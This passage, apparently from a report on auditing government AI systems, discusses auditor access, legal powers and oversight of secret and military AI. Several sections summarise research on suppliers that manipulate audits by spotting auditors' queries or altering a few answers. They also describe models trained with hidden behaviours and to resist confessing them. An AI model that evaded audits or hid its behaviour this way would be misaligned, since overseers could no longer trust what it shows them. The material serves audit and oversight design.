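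However, Sable's proofs leak information about a closed model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them. FlashProve keeps the weights hidden, but it doesn't check the random choice of words, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short as if it were complete. A computer has checked the mathematical proof of FlashProve's protocol, but the programs that implement the protocol have only been tested.

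Rounding differences make normal language models hard to replay exactly, so Sable and FlashProve both convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, which changes its output. The converted Qwen2.5 picks the same most likely next token as the original at only 86% of positions in a standard text. Solberg found that two newer models lost less than two percentage points on tests of knowledge and arithmetic after conversion. The office would have to use the converted model in its daily work, because a proof about the converted model is no evidence about summaries from the original.

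*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that takes less computation. It commits to the model's intermediate results in a Merkle tree and reveals only some of them for checking. Committing to a whole run took 5.8 milliseconds, and a check took 12 milliseconds. However, the checker sees some of the model's weights, and a spot check can miss a change that affects only a small part of the calculation.

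None of these methods shows whether the model's outputs are correct or fair. A valid proof for the woman's claim would show that version 3 turned her 22 input values into a score of 0.871, but the flag would still be a mistake because the wage register was out of date. Every flag would have a valid proof even if the model discriminated against people born abroad. The auditor also needs separate evidence that the official acted on the output that the proof covers.

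### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

British courts accepted computer records without such checks when they tried subpostmasters, the people who ran local Post Office branches. The shortfalls that the Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, reported at these branches often did not exist. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on the basis of Horizon's records, according to the Law Gazette.

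Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 let prosecutors in England and Wales use a computer record only if they showed that the computer had been working properly. The Post Office was among those who wanted this rule repealed, because a prosecution could fail on a technical requirement alone. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal. Since the rule ended, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

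A subpostmaster could hardly find such evidence, since the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the technical records. In 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu's staff had been able to change branch accounts remotely. A hash chain with outside checkpoints could have exposed some later changes, but not the software faults, because it would have preserved a false shortfall just as the program recorded it. Outside records might have helped more, because banks and other organisations whose transactions went through the branches kept their own accounts of them. Those accounts could have provided an independent check on part of the money.

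Parliament passed a law in 2024 that quashed many of the convictions. By 23 October 2025, the Ministry of Justice had assessed 1,002 cases and identified 611 people whose convictions the law had overturned, as Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026) records. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters, with support from the Post Office. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports complaints that the department is reviewing these cases too slowly.

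In the UK government's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, ministers accepted that Horizon had proved the presumption flawed. They asked for views in January 2025 through the consultation *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. In September 2026 the official page still listed the consultation as closed and showed no outcome, so the presumption apparently remains in force.

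Defenders of the presumption have a practical point, since courts handle computer records every day and few cases would justify an expert witness on whether a till or a clock was working. CILEX's *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025), from the professional body for legal executives, answers that lawyers would soon settle on standard evidence of a system's condition, which would limit the burden over time. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls for urgent reform and cites a fault in the courts' own software that made evidence disappear or appear to have disappeared. The practical argument for the presumption is weakest where one side holds all the logs, and a court could reasonably withhold the presumption until that side has disclosed them.

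Probable Futures considers both the old rule and the presumption outdated, because police and prosecutors now use systems whose outputs are probabilities. If the benefits office took a claimant to court over a score of 0.871 and showed that the computer had operated correctly, the court would still need to know how often people with that score turn out to be honest.

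## Access for outside reviewers

Subpostmasters could not challenge Horizon because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records. An outside reviewer of an AI system can easily end up in the same position. The reviewer's findings depend on how much access to the system the agency and the supplier give, and on whether any law requires them to give more.

### What each level of access reveals

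*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) observes that outside evaluators of the most advanced models had mostly worked with black-box access, in which an auditor sends inputs and sees outputs. It argues that black-box access misses too much for a rigorous audit. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access lets the auditor inspect, run and modify the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, design documents and the developer's own test results. The table applies these levels to the invented benefits office and adds published information and interviews.

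| Access | What the reviewer gets | Faults it can reveal | Faults that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published information | Register entry, summary of the impact assessment | No legal basis, no test on record | How the model behaves |
| Black-box queries | "Flagged" or "not flagged" for each test claim | Different results for claims that differ in one detail | Rare triggers, causes, answers altered for the audit |
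| Output scores | The score behind each flag | Differences too small to cross the threshold | Causes, most rare triggers |
| White-box access | The model file | Which inputs raise the score; inputs that make the model fail | Where a bias came from; how officials use the score |
| Training data and internal documents | The 60,000 past claims, design notes, test reports | Skewed data; faults the supplier knew about | Practices nobody wrote down |
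| Interviews | Time with investigators and developers | Workarounds, ignored warnings | Whatever the staff don't know or won't admit |

Output scores are useful to auditors because a threshold hides small differences. Suppose an auditor submits two claims that differ only in the claimant's country of birth, and the model scores them 0.79 and 0.82. Both are below the office's threshold of 0.83, so an auditor who sees only flags finds no difference. If other details in the claims raised both scores by 0.02, the office would investigate only the second claimant.

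With the model file, an auditor can calculate how a small change in each input would move the output. For a scoring model with 22 inputs, this only saves some time, since the auditor could vary them one by one. But a language model may receive a 1,000-token prompt as about four million numbers, and one calculation can show the effect of changing each number. Casper and colleagues report that searches guided by such calculations find failures more reliably than trial and error. An auditor can also retrain a copy of the model on a few examples to check whether a harmful ability that the supplier had suppressed comes back.

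White-box access can occasionally provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations in which the chatbot doesn't do this. It would be stronger evidence if no statistical test could tell from the model's internal values whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, though they admit that methods for reading these values are imperfect.

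An auditor can't tell from the weights where a bias came from. If the benefits model gives high scores to people with several short jobs, the auditor needs the training data to find out whether such people made more errors or investigators had checked them more often.

### Later evidence

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum auditors need, because it provides evidence about the actual system, whatever technique that system uses. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That claim is too strong, because a supplier that recognises an auditor's queries can answer them differently.

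*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how few answers a supplier needs to change to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor sends 400 test claims, 200 from each of two groups, and fails the model if the groups' flag rates differ by more than a set limit. Changing one answer moves that group's rate by 0.005, so a supplier whose model exceeds the limit by 0.01 can pass by changing two answers. If the auditor already knows the true answers to 50 of the 400 claims and the supplier can't tell which, the chance of catching the change is a little over one in five.

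Their remedy is to have the supplier label a much larger set of claims, say 40,000, and let the auditor retrieve 400 of the answers through an encryption method that conceals which ones. The supplier would then have to falsify about 200 answers to shift the result by the same 0.01. If the benefits office seals its logs as it writes them, it is simpler for an auditor to query the model with real claims from last year and compare the answers with the logged scores. This doesn't work for invented claims, which have no entry in the log.

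As a roughly similar case, Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up.

A black-box auditor also needs outside knowledge. According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), an auditor must already have a good idea of the correct answers to detect altered ones. *P2NIA* (2025) proves that errors in estimates of unfairness are proportional to the auditor's error about the population. For example, the benefits model might flag 10% of people with several short jobs and 1% of everyone else. It would then flag 1.9% of claimants born abroad if 10% of them have several short jobs, but an auditor who assumes that only 5% do would estimate 1.45%.

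*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against Casper and colleagues. It tested 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and then trained further to remove most of its tendency to confess. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access had ten guesses at each model's behaviour and found it in 35.5% of attempts. The best black-box tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target model to complete, raised this to 58.0%. White-box tools helped with some of the easier models, but none matched the best black-box tools overall, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

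This weakens the claim that looking inside a model finds more faults, at least with these tools, but it doesn't make ordinary access sufficient. The best tool fed the model raw text without the usual chat format, which many suppliers don't allow, and it still failed in 42% of attempts. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with no access to training data. For the benefits office's scoring model, an auditor should ask for the file and the training data, since both are small and easy to analyse. For a rented language model, permission to run thousands of unrestricted queries may be more useful than access to the weights.

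### GAO's review of DOGE's access

Audit offices usually have a legal right to see an agency's records. The American audit office, GAO, gained little from that right in a review it published in September 2026. The review concerned the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was set up by executive order in January 2025 to modernise federal technology. The order required agency heads to give DOGE's central office full and prompt access to all unclassified records and IT systems. Members of Congress asked GAO which systems the DOGE teams at six agencies could enter, and whether the teams had followed security rules. The review examined people's use of databases, but GAO would rely on the same powers to examine an agency's AI model.

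GAO's *DOGE* (2026) reports that four agencies acknowledged giving their teams access to more than 23 systems. GAO could not determine whether team members could view personal information or change data in those systems. The table combines GAO's findings with details from Bracken's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026).

| Agency | Answers on access | Answers on security controls |
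|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Confirmed various levels of access to eight systems | Six members had a privacy briefing and four finished security training; no evidence for the rest |
| Education | Two of six members had access; level not given | Signed rules of behaviour for five of the six |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Partial | One background check under way, one from 2017 with no result given |
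| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | Partial | None |
| Small Business Administration | None | None |
| Veterans Affairs | None | None |

The oceanic agency's general counsel argued that GAO had no authority to audit at the request of a ranking member, the senior minority-party member of a congressional committee. The consumer bureau, the securities regulator and the education department cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. The bureau also complained of an undue burden. GAO replied that none of these reasons "alter or diminish" its right of access, that it had routinely obtained such information from these agencies, and that it must keep the material as confidential as the agency providing it does.

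GAO has the stronger argument about ranking members. The statute allows the comptroller general, who heads GAO, to begin an evaluation without any request from Congress, so it should not matter who suggested one. The objection about lawsuits is also weak. According to the Office of Rep. Bobby Scott, the health department stated it more candidly in a separate review, saying it was worried about discrepancies between what it gave the courts and what it gave GAO. Auditors compare records specifically to find such discrepancies.

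GAO concluded that Congress and the public "lack assurance" that the agencies had protected the data. This finding reflects missing evidence and doesn't establish that anyone misused the systems. GAO could reach more specific findings where it got the records. At the Treasury's payments bureau, it tested 14 security controls and found that several were incomplete and that one DOGE team member had failed to secure information properly. At the National Labor Relations Board, it found no evidence that DOGE staff had entered any system between 16 April and 25 July 2025. A whistleblower had alleged unlawful access in March, before that period, so the finding does not settle that complaint, which the board's inspector general is investigating.

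If an agency refuses a written demand for records, GAO can report this to Congress and, after a further 20 days, sue. The president or the White House budget director can block the suit by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations. GAO has rarely sued. A court dismissed its 2002 suit for records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force, ruling that the comptroller general had no standing. Congress confirmed GAO's right to sue in a 2017 law.

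Leaders of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) have told staff to consider narrower requests, keep track of missed deadlines and ask members of Congress to apply pressure, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog*. GAO's general counsel told a staff meeting in May 2026 that there had been "some outright denials", but later told NOTUS that GAO was getting what it needed for most of its work. GAO also met resistance under President Biden, when the education department regularly delayed its answers and GAO needed Congress's help to complete a review of the student aid form.

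### What European regulators can demand

Under Article 74 of the AI Act, suppliers must give a market surveillance authority full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data they used to train and test it. The authority may work remotely, through a secure interface. It can demand source code only with a reasoned request, and only if it both needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and has exhausted the tests it can run with the documents and data, or found them insufficient.

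An authority examining the benefits office's model would therefore start with the 60,000 past claims and the test reports. If these did not explain a difference between groups, it could ask for the code. However, a learned model's code explains little without its weights, and Article 74 does not mention weights. Annex VII of the Act does cover them, by letting notified bodies see a trained model and its parameters once other means have failed. A supplier could argue from this difference in wording that regulators have no right to see the weights, although a court might well disagree.

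Article 77 of the EU AI Act gives bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, access to documentation that the Act requires. If the documents are not enough, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. In the proposal that led to the 2026 amendments, the European Commission wanted them to request documents through that authority too. They would not have to approach each supplier separately, but they would depend on how quickly the authority acted.

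A supplier that gives an authority false or incomplete information can be fined up to 7.5 million euros or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined. Most of these powers exist to enforce the high-risk duties, so they may be of little use against the benefits office's 2025 model before August 2030.

### Three American rulings

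A person who challenges a decision in court may be able to obtain evidence the agency refused to give them. American judges have disagreed about how much a defendant or an employee needs to see.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis appealed his six-year prison sentence. The judge had mentioned his high-risk rating from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. The program's maker would not reveal how it weighted each factor. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and public records behind the rating and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required a written warning about the program's secrecy and studies suggesting that the program may rate minority offenders too harshly.

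Checking the inputs verifies only part of a score. The woman with three short jobs could have confirmed that the wage register listed two, but she could not have told from that whether the benefits model gave the mismatch too much weight.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas considered a school district's use of secret software to estimate each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. The district could dismiss teachers with low scores. Teachers could not recalculate their scores, and the district did not verify them. The judge pointed out that a data-entry mistake or a bug could cause someone to lose a job, and that correcting one teacher's score could change other people's. He let the claim of unfair procedure go to trial but rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims.

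The judge did not think the software company had to give up its trade secrets. He reasoned that if an agency can't use a secret algorithm and still provide a fair procedure, it should stop using the algorithm for such decisions. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to the code of TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. Prosecutors had relied on the program in a murder case. Its maker had offered to let the defence inspect the code under supervision, if they took only handwritten notes and accepted a $1 million liability for leaks. The maker considered the published validation studies sufficient, and estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take more than eight years. The court answered that a program can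 contain mistakes even if the science behind it is sound, and mentioned faults in two similar programs.

The court ordered disclosure under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. In similar cases, judges must consider how specific the request is, whether expert evidence supports it, how to protect the trade secret, and any other relevant facts. Pickett was facing a murder charge. A court would probably be less willing to order this much disclosure for a claimant whose money arrived five weeks late. None of the three rulings binds courts across the country.

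### Trade secrets, security and gaming

Suppliers object that auditors might leak their models to competitors. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can do most white-box work without taking a copy of the model. An auditor could run analyses through a remote interface, or work on a machine in the supplier's building under a confidentiality agreement. International nuclear inspectors and financial auditors already handle secrets in similar ways. Staff who move to a competitor may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors do.

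Remote access needs careful design because an outsider who sees some combinations of a model's internal values can reconstruct its weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting a supplier object to a particular request and having someone rule on the objection. They also describe an arrangement in which the auditor writes tests on a mock model with mock data, and the supplier runs them on the real model and data. The auditor then needs proof that the supplier used the real model, such as a published fingerprint.

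Agencies also worry that claimants who knew the threshold or the weights could adjust their claims to avoid a flag. This is a good reason not to publish these details, but it doesn't justify withholding them from an auditor who must keep them confidential. The same applies to claimants' personal data, which an audit office can examine on the agency's premises. Classified systems need separate arrangements.

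Granting access in stages can meet many of these objections. At the benefits office, an auditor might begin with documents and decision records, go on to remote tests, and open the model file in a secure room only if the tests leave a difference unexplained. The parties should agree in advance what result triggers each step and how many days the supplier has to respond. Otherwise the supplier can stall at every stage, and the auditor may run out of time before finishing the earlier tests.

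### Who chooses, pays and edits the auditor

An auditor with full access may still have reasons to be lenient. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that research on manipulated audits usually treats the company as the adversary and trusts the auditor. It designs a defence for when one of several auditors colludes with the company. A more common reason for leniency is that the auditor depends on the company for its next contract.

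In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors disclose financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't seek out a lenient one, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want auditors to be paid in ways that don't make them dependent on the company they audit. Several authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, so they have an interest in the growth of this market, but the proposed rules would also restrict those organisations.

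One four-level scale ranks audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest level, which its creators consider the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception, but they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) similarly says that black-box access with little information and little time supports only basic assurance.

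Public funding doesn't guarantee that a reviewer is independent. Talking Points Memo's *With Democrats on the Cusp of Control* reports that President Trump nominated Eric Ueland to head GAO in November 2026. Ueland is second in command at OMB, the White House budget office, which wrote the federal AI rules and receives agencies' reports of waivers. The 15-year term is meant to protect GAO's head from political pressure, but it would also keep a partisan choice in office long after the president has left.

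A Senate committee aide said that Trump's nomination of a new GAO head had bypassed the process through which both parties in Congress help choose one (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*). The committee had advanced the nomination by 1 December, but a retiring Republican senator was keeping it out of a planned vote on a group of nominees (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*).

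AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators access for longer periods. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | GAO at a federal agency |
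|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | The company's consent | Agreements with the company | Federal law |
| Extent | Similar to an employee's | An agreed scope for each | The agency's records, with legal exceptions |
| Control over the report | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | The agency comments on a draft; GAO decides |
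| If access is refused | No statutory power to compel it | No statutory power to compel it | GAO can sue |

Anthropic compares the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. The comparison fits their daily access, but a bank examiner works for a regulator, and the bank can't send the examiner away. Still, the METR staff may learn more about a model in one month than GAO learned about DOGE in 18 months, because Anthropic wants them there.

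Neither kind of access can replace the other. If the benefits office rents a language model from one of these companies, an embedded evaluator might find that the model tends to leave facts out of long summaries. The evaluator would have no reason to look at the office's prompts or at the claimants whose doctor's letters went missing. The audit office has to use its own powers at the agency to examine those.

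## Auditing secret police, intelligence and military systems

GAO can sue a federal agency that withholds records, but not over activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Secrecy also removes most other ways of discovering a fault. Suppose an intelligence service copies the benefits office's 100,000 claim files and runs a model over them to find people who may be financing a banned group. The model flags 200 claimants, and the service begins reading their messages without telling them. No public register lists the model. The woman with three short jobs could appeal because her money came late, but these claimants notice nothing that would lead them to complain. If one of them eventually stands trial, prosecutors may present only the evidence officers gathered later, and the court may never hear about the model.

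### Reviewers with security clearance

Governments replace these public checks with reviewers who are allowed to see secrets. Inspectors general work inside American departments and hold clearances, so they can examine a classified system where it runs. The defense secretary can stop the department's inspector general from auditing intelligence matters or sensitive operations, but Congress then receives an explanation. Legislators on intelligence committees can question officials in private. Few of these legislators are engineers, so they depend on cleared technical staff, and they can't ask an outside expert about a system they aren't free to describe.

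In Britain, a judicial commissioner (a serving or retired senior judge) must approve most surveillance warrants after a minister has decided to issue them. Commissioners consider whether the intrusion is necessary and proportionate, and can get technical advice from a standing panel, but they may not know how often the model that suggested the target is wrong. People who suspect unlawful surveillance can complain to a special court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can examine secret evidence in their absence. If they lose, the tribunal tells them only that it has made no determination in their favour, so they don't learn whether they were watched.

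### What the AI Act excludes

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company uses them. The intelligence service's model falls outside the Act while the service uses it only to protect national security, but if the police borrow it to investigate ordinary benefit fraud, the Act covers that use. The benefits office's scoring model doesn't become exempt because a secret service has copied its files.

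The Act covers police and migration systems but makes less information about them public. They are registered in a closed section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities, usually those for data protection, can read. Their entries also have fewer fields and omit the description of the system's data and operating logic. Under the Act, notice to people affected by police systems follows the EU's directive on police data, which lets states delay or withhold it. If a police or migration authority builds a high-risk system itself, the technical documentation stays on the authority's premises, and only inspectors with the right clearance may read it. The Act provides no such review by cleared inspectors for intelligence services and armies, which are subject only to national law.

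### The American framework and the weapons directive

National security systems are exempt from OMB's civilian rules. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set separate rules for them in October 2024. It prohibited some uses, listed others as high-impact and set minimum practices for the high-impact uses.

President Trump rescinded the underlying memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to write a new governance policy with reporting requirements. The policy should be as consistent as possible with OMB's civilian rules, "to the extent appropriate". NSPM-11 doesn't require officials to publish the policy, and it provides for a classified annex.

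The new memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for civil liberties. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to meet these requirements. An auditor can check whether an agency completed a risk assessment before it switched a system on, but someone still has to turn "consistent with civil liberties" into steps the auditor can check.

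The second, older American document is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and which the department last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and sets lighter requirements for weapons with less autonomy.

| | Framework of October 2024 | Directive 3000.09, version of January 2023 |
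|---|---|---|
| Status | Rescinded on 5 June 2026 | Apparently still in force; revision due by 3 September 2026 |
| Inventory | Yearly list of high-impact uses, sent to the national security adviser | None; a separate law requires yearly reports to Congress on approvals and deployments until 2029 |
| Testing | Risk assessment and realistic tests before use, then monitoring | Verification and realistic tests, repeated after changes |
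| Logs | No set fields for a decision record | Technology and data that the relevant staff can audit; no set log for each attack |
| Senior approval | An agency's chief AI officer could waive practices for up to a year | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs approve before development and again before fielding |

The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. The June memorandum also ordered a revision of the directive and requires a review every year. No revised text was public by early December 2026. If the department has changed the directive, the law requires it to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days, so some legislators may know more than the public.

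Outsiders can't tell how often the Pentagon uses the senior review. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). By 2023 the department was declining to say which weapons it had reviewed, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still describes the department as "largely unforthcoming".

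The directive also doesn't cover much of the military AI now in use. If a language model proposes a target and an officer approves it, the weapon has not selected the target by itself, so the directive doesn't require senior review, however quickly the officer gave approval. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the whole chain of software from sensor to strike should count as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* prefers tighter definitions within the current structure, because officials and commentators often confuse the existing categories. There is a similar dispute over "principal basis" in civilian agencies, where human approval can also move a system out of the strict category.

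Congress may close part of the gap. The Senate's version of this year's defence bill would require the department to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share its safety tests with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A Senate committee approved these rules in the summer (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

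### The Dutch intelligence supervisor

The Dutch intelligence supervisor, the CTIVD, has much stronger access than GAO had in its DOGE review. This independent committee checks whether the civilian and military intelligence services, the AIVD and MIVD, obey the law. According to its *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), CTIVD staff have direct access to all relevant information and systems. They can search for policies and recorded messages themselves instead of asking for a selection, then question officers, who must answer, if necessary under oath. The CTIVD can also hire outside experts.

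The CTIVD publishes as much as it can. The services indicate which passages of a draft are state secrets, and the secret findings go to the ministers and to the CIVD, a confidential committee of the lower house. In 2025 the CTIVD completed one report that it kept entirely secret and another with a secret annex. It examines only whether the services' work is lawful and leaves ministers, parliament and the Court of Audit to assess whether it is effective. If the CTIVD examined the model that searched the claim files, it could find every step lawful without establishing how well the model identified financiers.

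Automated analysis has been hard to check even with this access. The CTIVD's *Voortgangsrapportage III* describes plans to examine a sample of this analysis. Reviewers can't take secret files home, and the pandemic interrupted the work. In 2020 the CTIVD reported that it had been unable to finish and could use only provisional findings.

The next study, by the CTIVD (2021), examined commercial tools that automatically search social media, leaked data and other open sources. It looked at, among other things, whether the services had checked that the data were reliable, and concluded that the law provided too few safeguards for tools this intrusive. The AIVD made the report available to the public, along with the government's letter to parliament, in *CTIVD-rapport NR 74 over Automated OSINT* (2022).

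The services may intercept a whole stream of communications, partly on the assurance that a filter will discard most of it. According to a later CTIVD report, *Filteren uit een ongerichte stroom gegevens*, they can also search the same stream with selectors (search terms such as phone numbers) from other investigations, so data intercepted for one purpose can serve another. The CTIVD found that the law allows this but doubted whether the legislature had foreseen it. An outsider could hardly have raised the point, because the approval is secret.

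The most relevant findings concern bulk datasets, large collections in which most people are not and never will be under investigation. The 100,000 claim files would be such a dataset. The Ministerie van BZK's *Kamerbrief inzake aanbieding rapport nr. 84 van de CTIVD* (2026) records that the CTIVD announced this study in September 2024 and delivered it to the minister on 11 June 2026. Many of the findings stemmed from poor technical management and weak internal control over who had access to which data. The services are now building software that automatically ends an officer's access when the permission expires, and they have promised more logging to detect improper access sooner.

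A second body, the TIB, approves the services' use of intrusive powers in advance. *Veiligheid en grondrechten in balans* (2026), written for parliament by the Rathenau Instituut, a public research institute, reports that a temporary law has dropped the TIB's review of automated analysis for one type of bulk data and relaxed several retention limits. The government is basing a permanent law on this one and plans to merge the two supervisors. Checks afterwards can replace advance approval only if the logs record who searched for what, and the CTIVD has just found weaknesses in this logging.

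The CTIVD's powers depend on which of its two departments handles a case. Under the main intelligence law of 2017, the supervision department's findings don't bind ministers, but the complaints department can give orders. In June 2022, the complaints department ordered the services to destroy five bulk datasets that they had kept too long. Most audit offices lack this power, but using it required a complaint from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, which already knew from published oversight reports that such datasets existed.

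### Secret tests and missing outcomes

The auditor needs to know how a model performs on intercepted messages or satellite images that the supplier has never seen, even if the supplier may have tested it thoroughly on public data. Only cleared staff can run that test, and few people can repeat it or search the model for hidden triggers. The June memorandum calls for standard test methods for national security AI, which officials will publish only "where appropriate". A service could make its secret tests more credible by giving the supervisor a digital fingerprint of the test data, the model and the pass mark beforehand, so that nobody could later drop difficult cases without being detected.

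It is harder to find out whether a predicted threat was real. Suppose 10 of the 100,000 claimants finance the banned group, and the 200 flagged people include six of them. To estimate how many the model missed, an auditor might investigate 2,000 unflagged claimants at random, but there is a 92% chance that this sample would include none of the four financiers the model missed. A sample of this size works for ordinary benefit errors, because if 5% of claims are wrong, it will contain about 100 of them. The service would also have to spy on 2,000 people whom nobody suspected.

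It is also hard to tell whether the model was right about the people it flagged. If officers watch a claimant for a year and find nothing, she may be innocent or may have been careful. Officers can also prevent the event the model predicted. An auditor can test the model on old cases that ended in a conviction, but those are the cases the service already knew how to find. The auditor can get firmer results on narrower questions, such as whether the underlying data were current and how many flags officers dropped within a month.

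### Targets approved in minutes

Military targeting adds time pressure. NOTUS reported that Anthropic's Claude helped to organise 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once, so each target may have received more attention than that. If 50 teams shared the work equally, each would have had 72 minutes per attack. An auditor can't tell how long officers spent on each target without a log of when each officer opened the target file, what the screen displayed and when the officer approved the target. Software has to write this log, because officers won't stop to type reasons in the middle of an attack.

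The log should also record the dates of the underlying data. Early in the war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. It isn't clear whether a model helped choose the school, but this is the same kind of error as the late entry in the wage register, and a human who checks a model's proposal against the same outdated record won't catch it.

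Auditors also lack a measurable standard for the officer's role. The Senate bill requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without specifying them. According to The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", NATO requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states have called for "meaningful human control". A commander could make any of these phrases checkable by specifying, for each type of target, how recent the data must be and which independent source the officer must consult.

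### Suppliers who can't see the use

In civilian work, a language model's supplier can keep a second record of how the model is used. On a classified network, the agency controls the machines and the logs, and the supplier may see neither. Suppliers do know something about the work. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes a close relationship between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records that The Intercept had to sue to get. But a company whose engineers help install a model may not learn what officers later ask it.

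A supplier can set conditions on the use of its models, but it can't check on its own whether a classified user follows them. In early 2026 Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against it, according to Arms Control Today. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use". Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's conditions, Anthropic would have needed someone with access to the classified logs to find out whether officers were following them. A supplier that accepted "any lawful use" would need the same help to find out whether the uses were lawful.

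Under the June memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a reasonable demand, because a supplier could otherwise switch off a system during a battle. But a reviewer can read a model's log without controlling the model. An inspector general could keep a separate copy of prompts and outputs on the classified network, where the unit using the model can't access it, and check samples against the contract. The supplier would receive only a verdict, such as "no use outside the agreed terms in the 500 sessions examined".

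### Whether cleared review is enough

The case for secrecy is strong for some kinds of information. If the intelligence service published the features its model uses, the financiers could change how they move money. Even an error rate can help them if it reveals that the model misses most payments below 200 euros. Test images reveal what an army can detect. Foreign services often share intelligence on condition that the recipient does not pass it on.

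Review by people with security clearance addresses most of these concerns, because they can read logs on the service's premises without revealing anything to the people under surveillance. The CTIVD already has such direct access, and it can report sensitive findings in the secret annex without publishing them. Intelligence from abroad is harder to review, since the foreign service may object to a supervisor seeing it. A government can deal with this by negotiating access for its supervisor as part of the sharing agreement.

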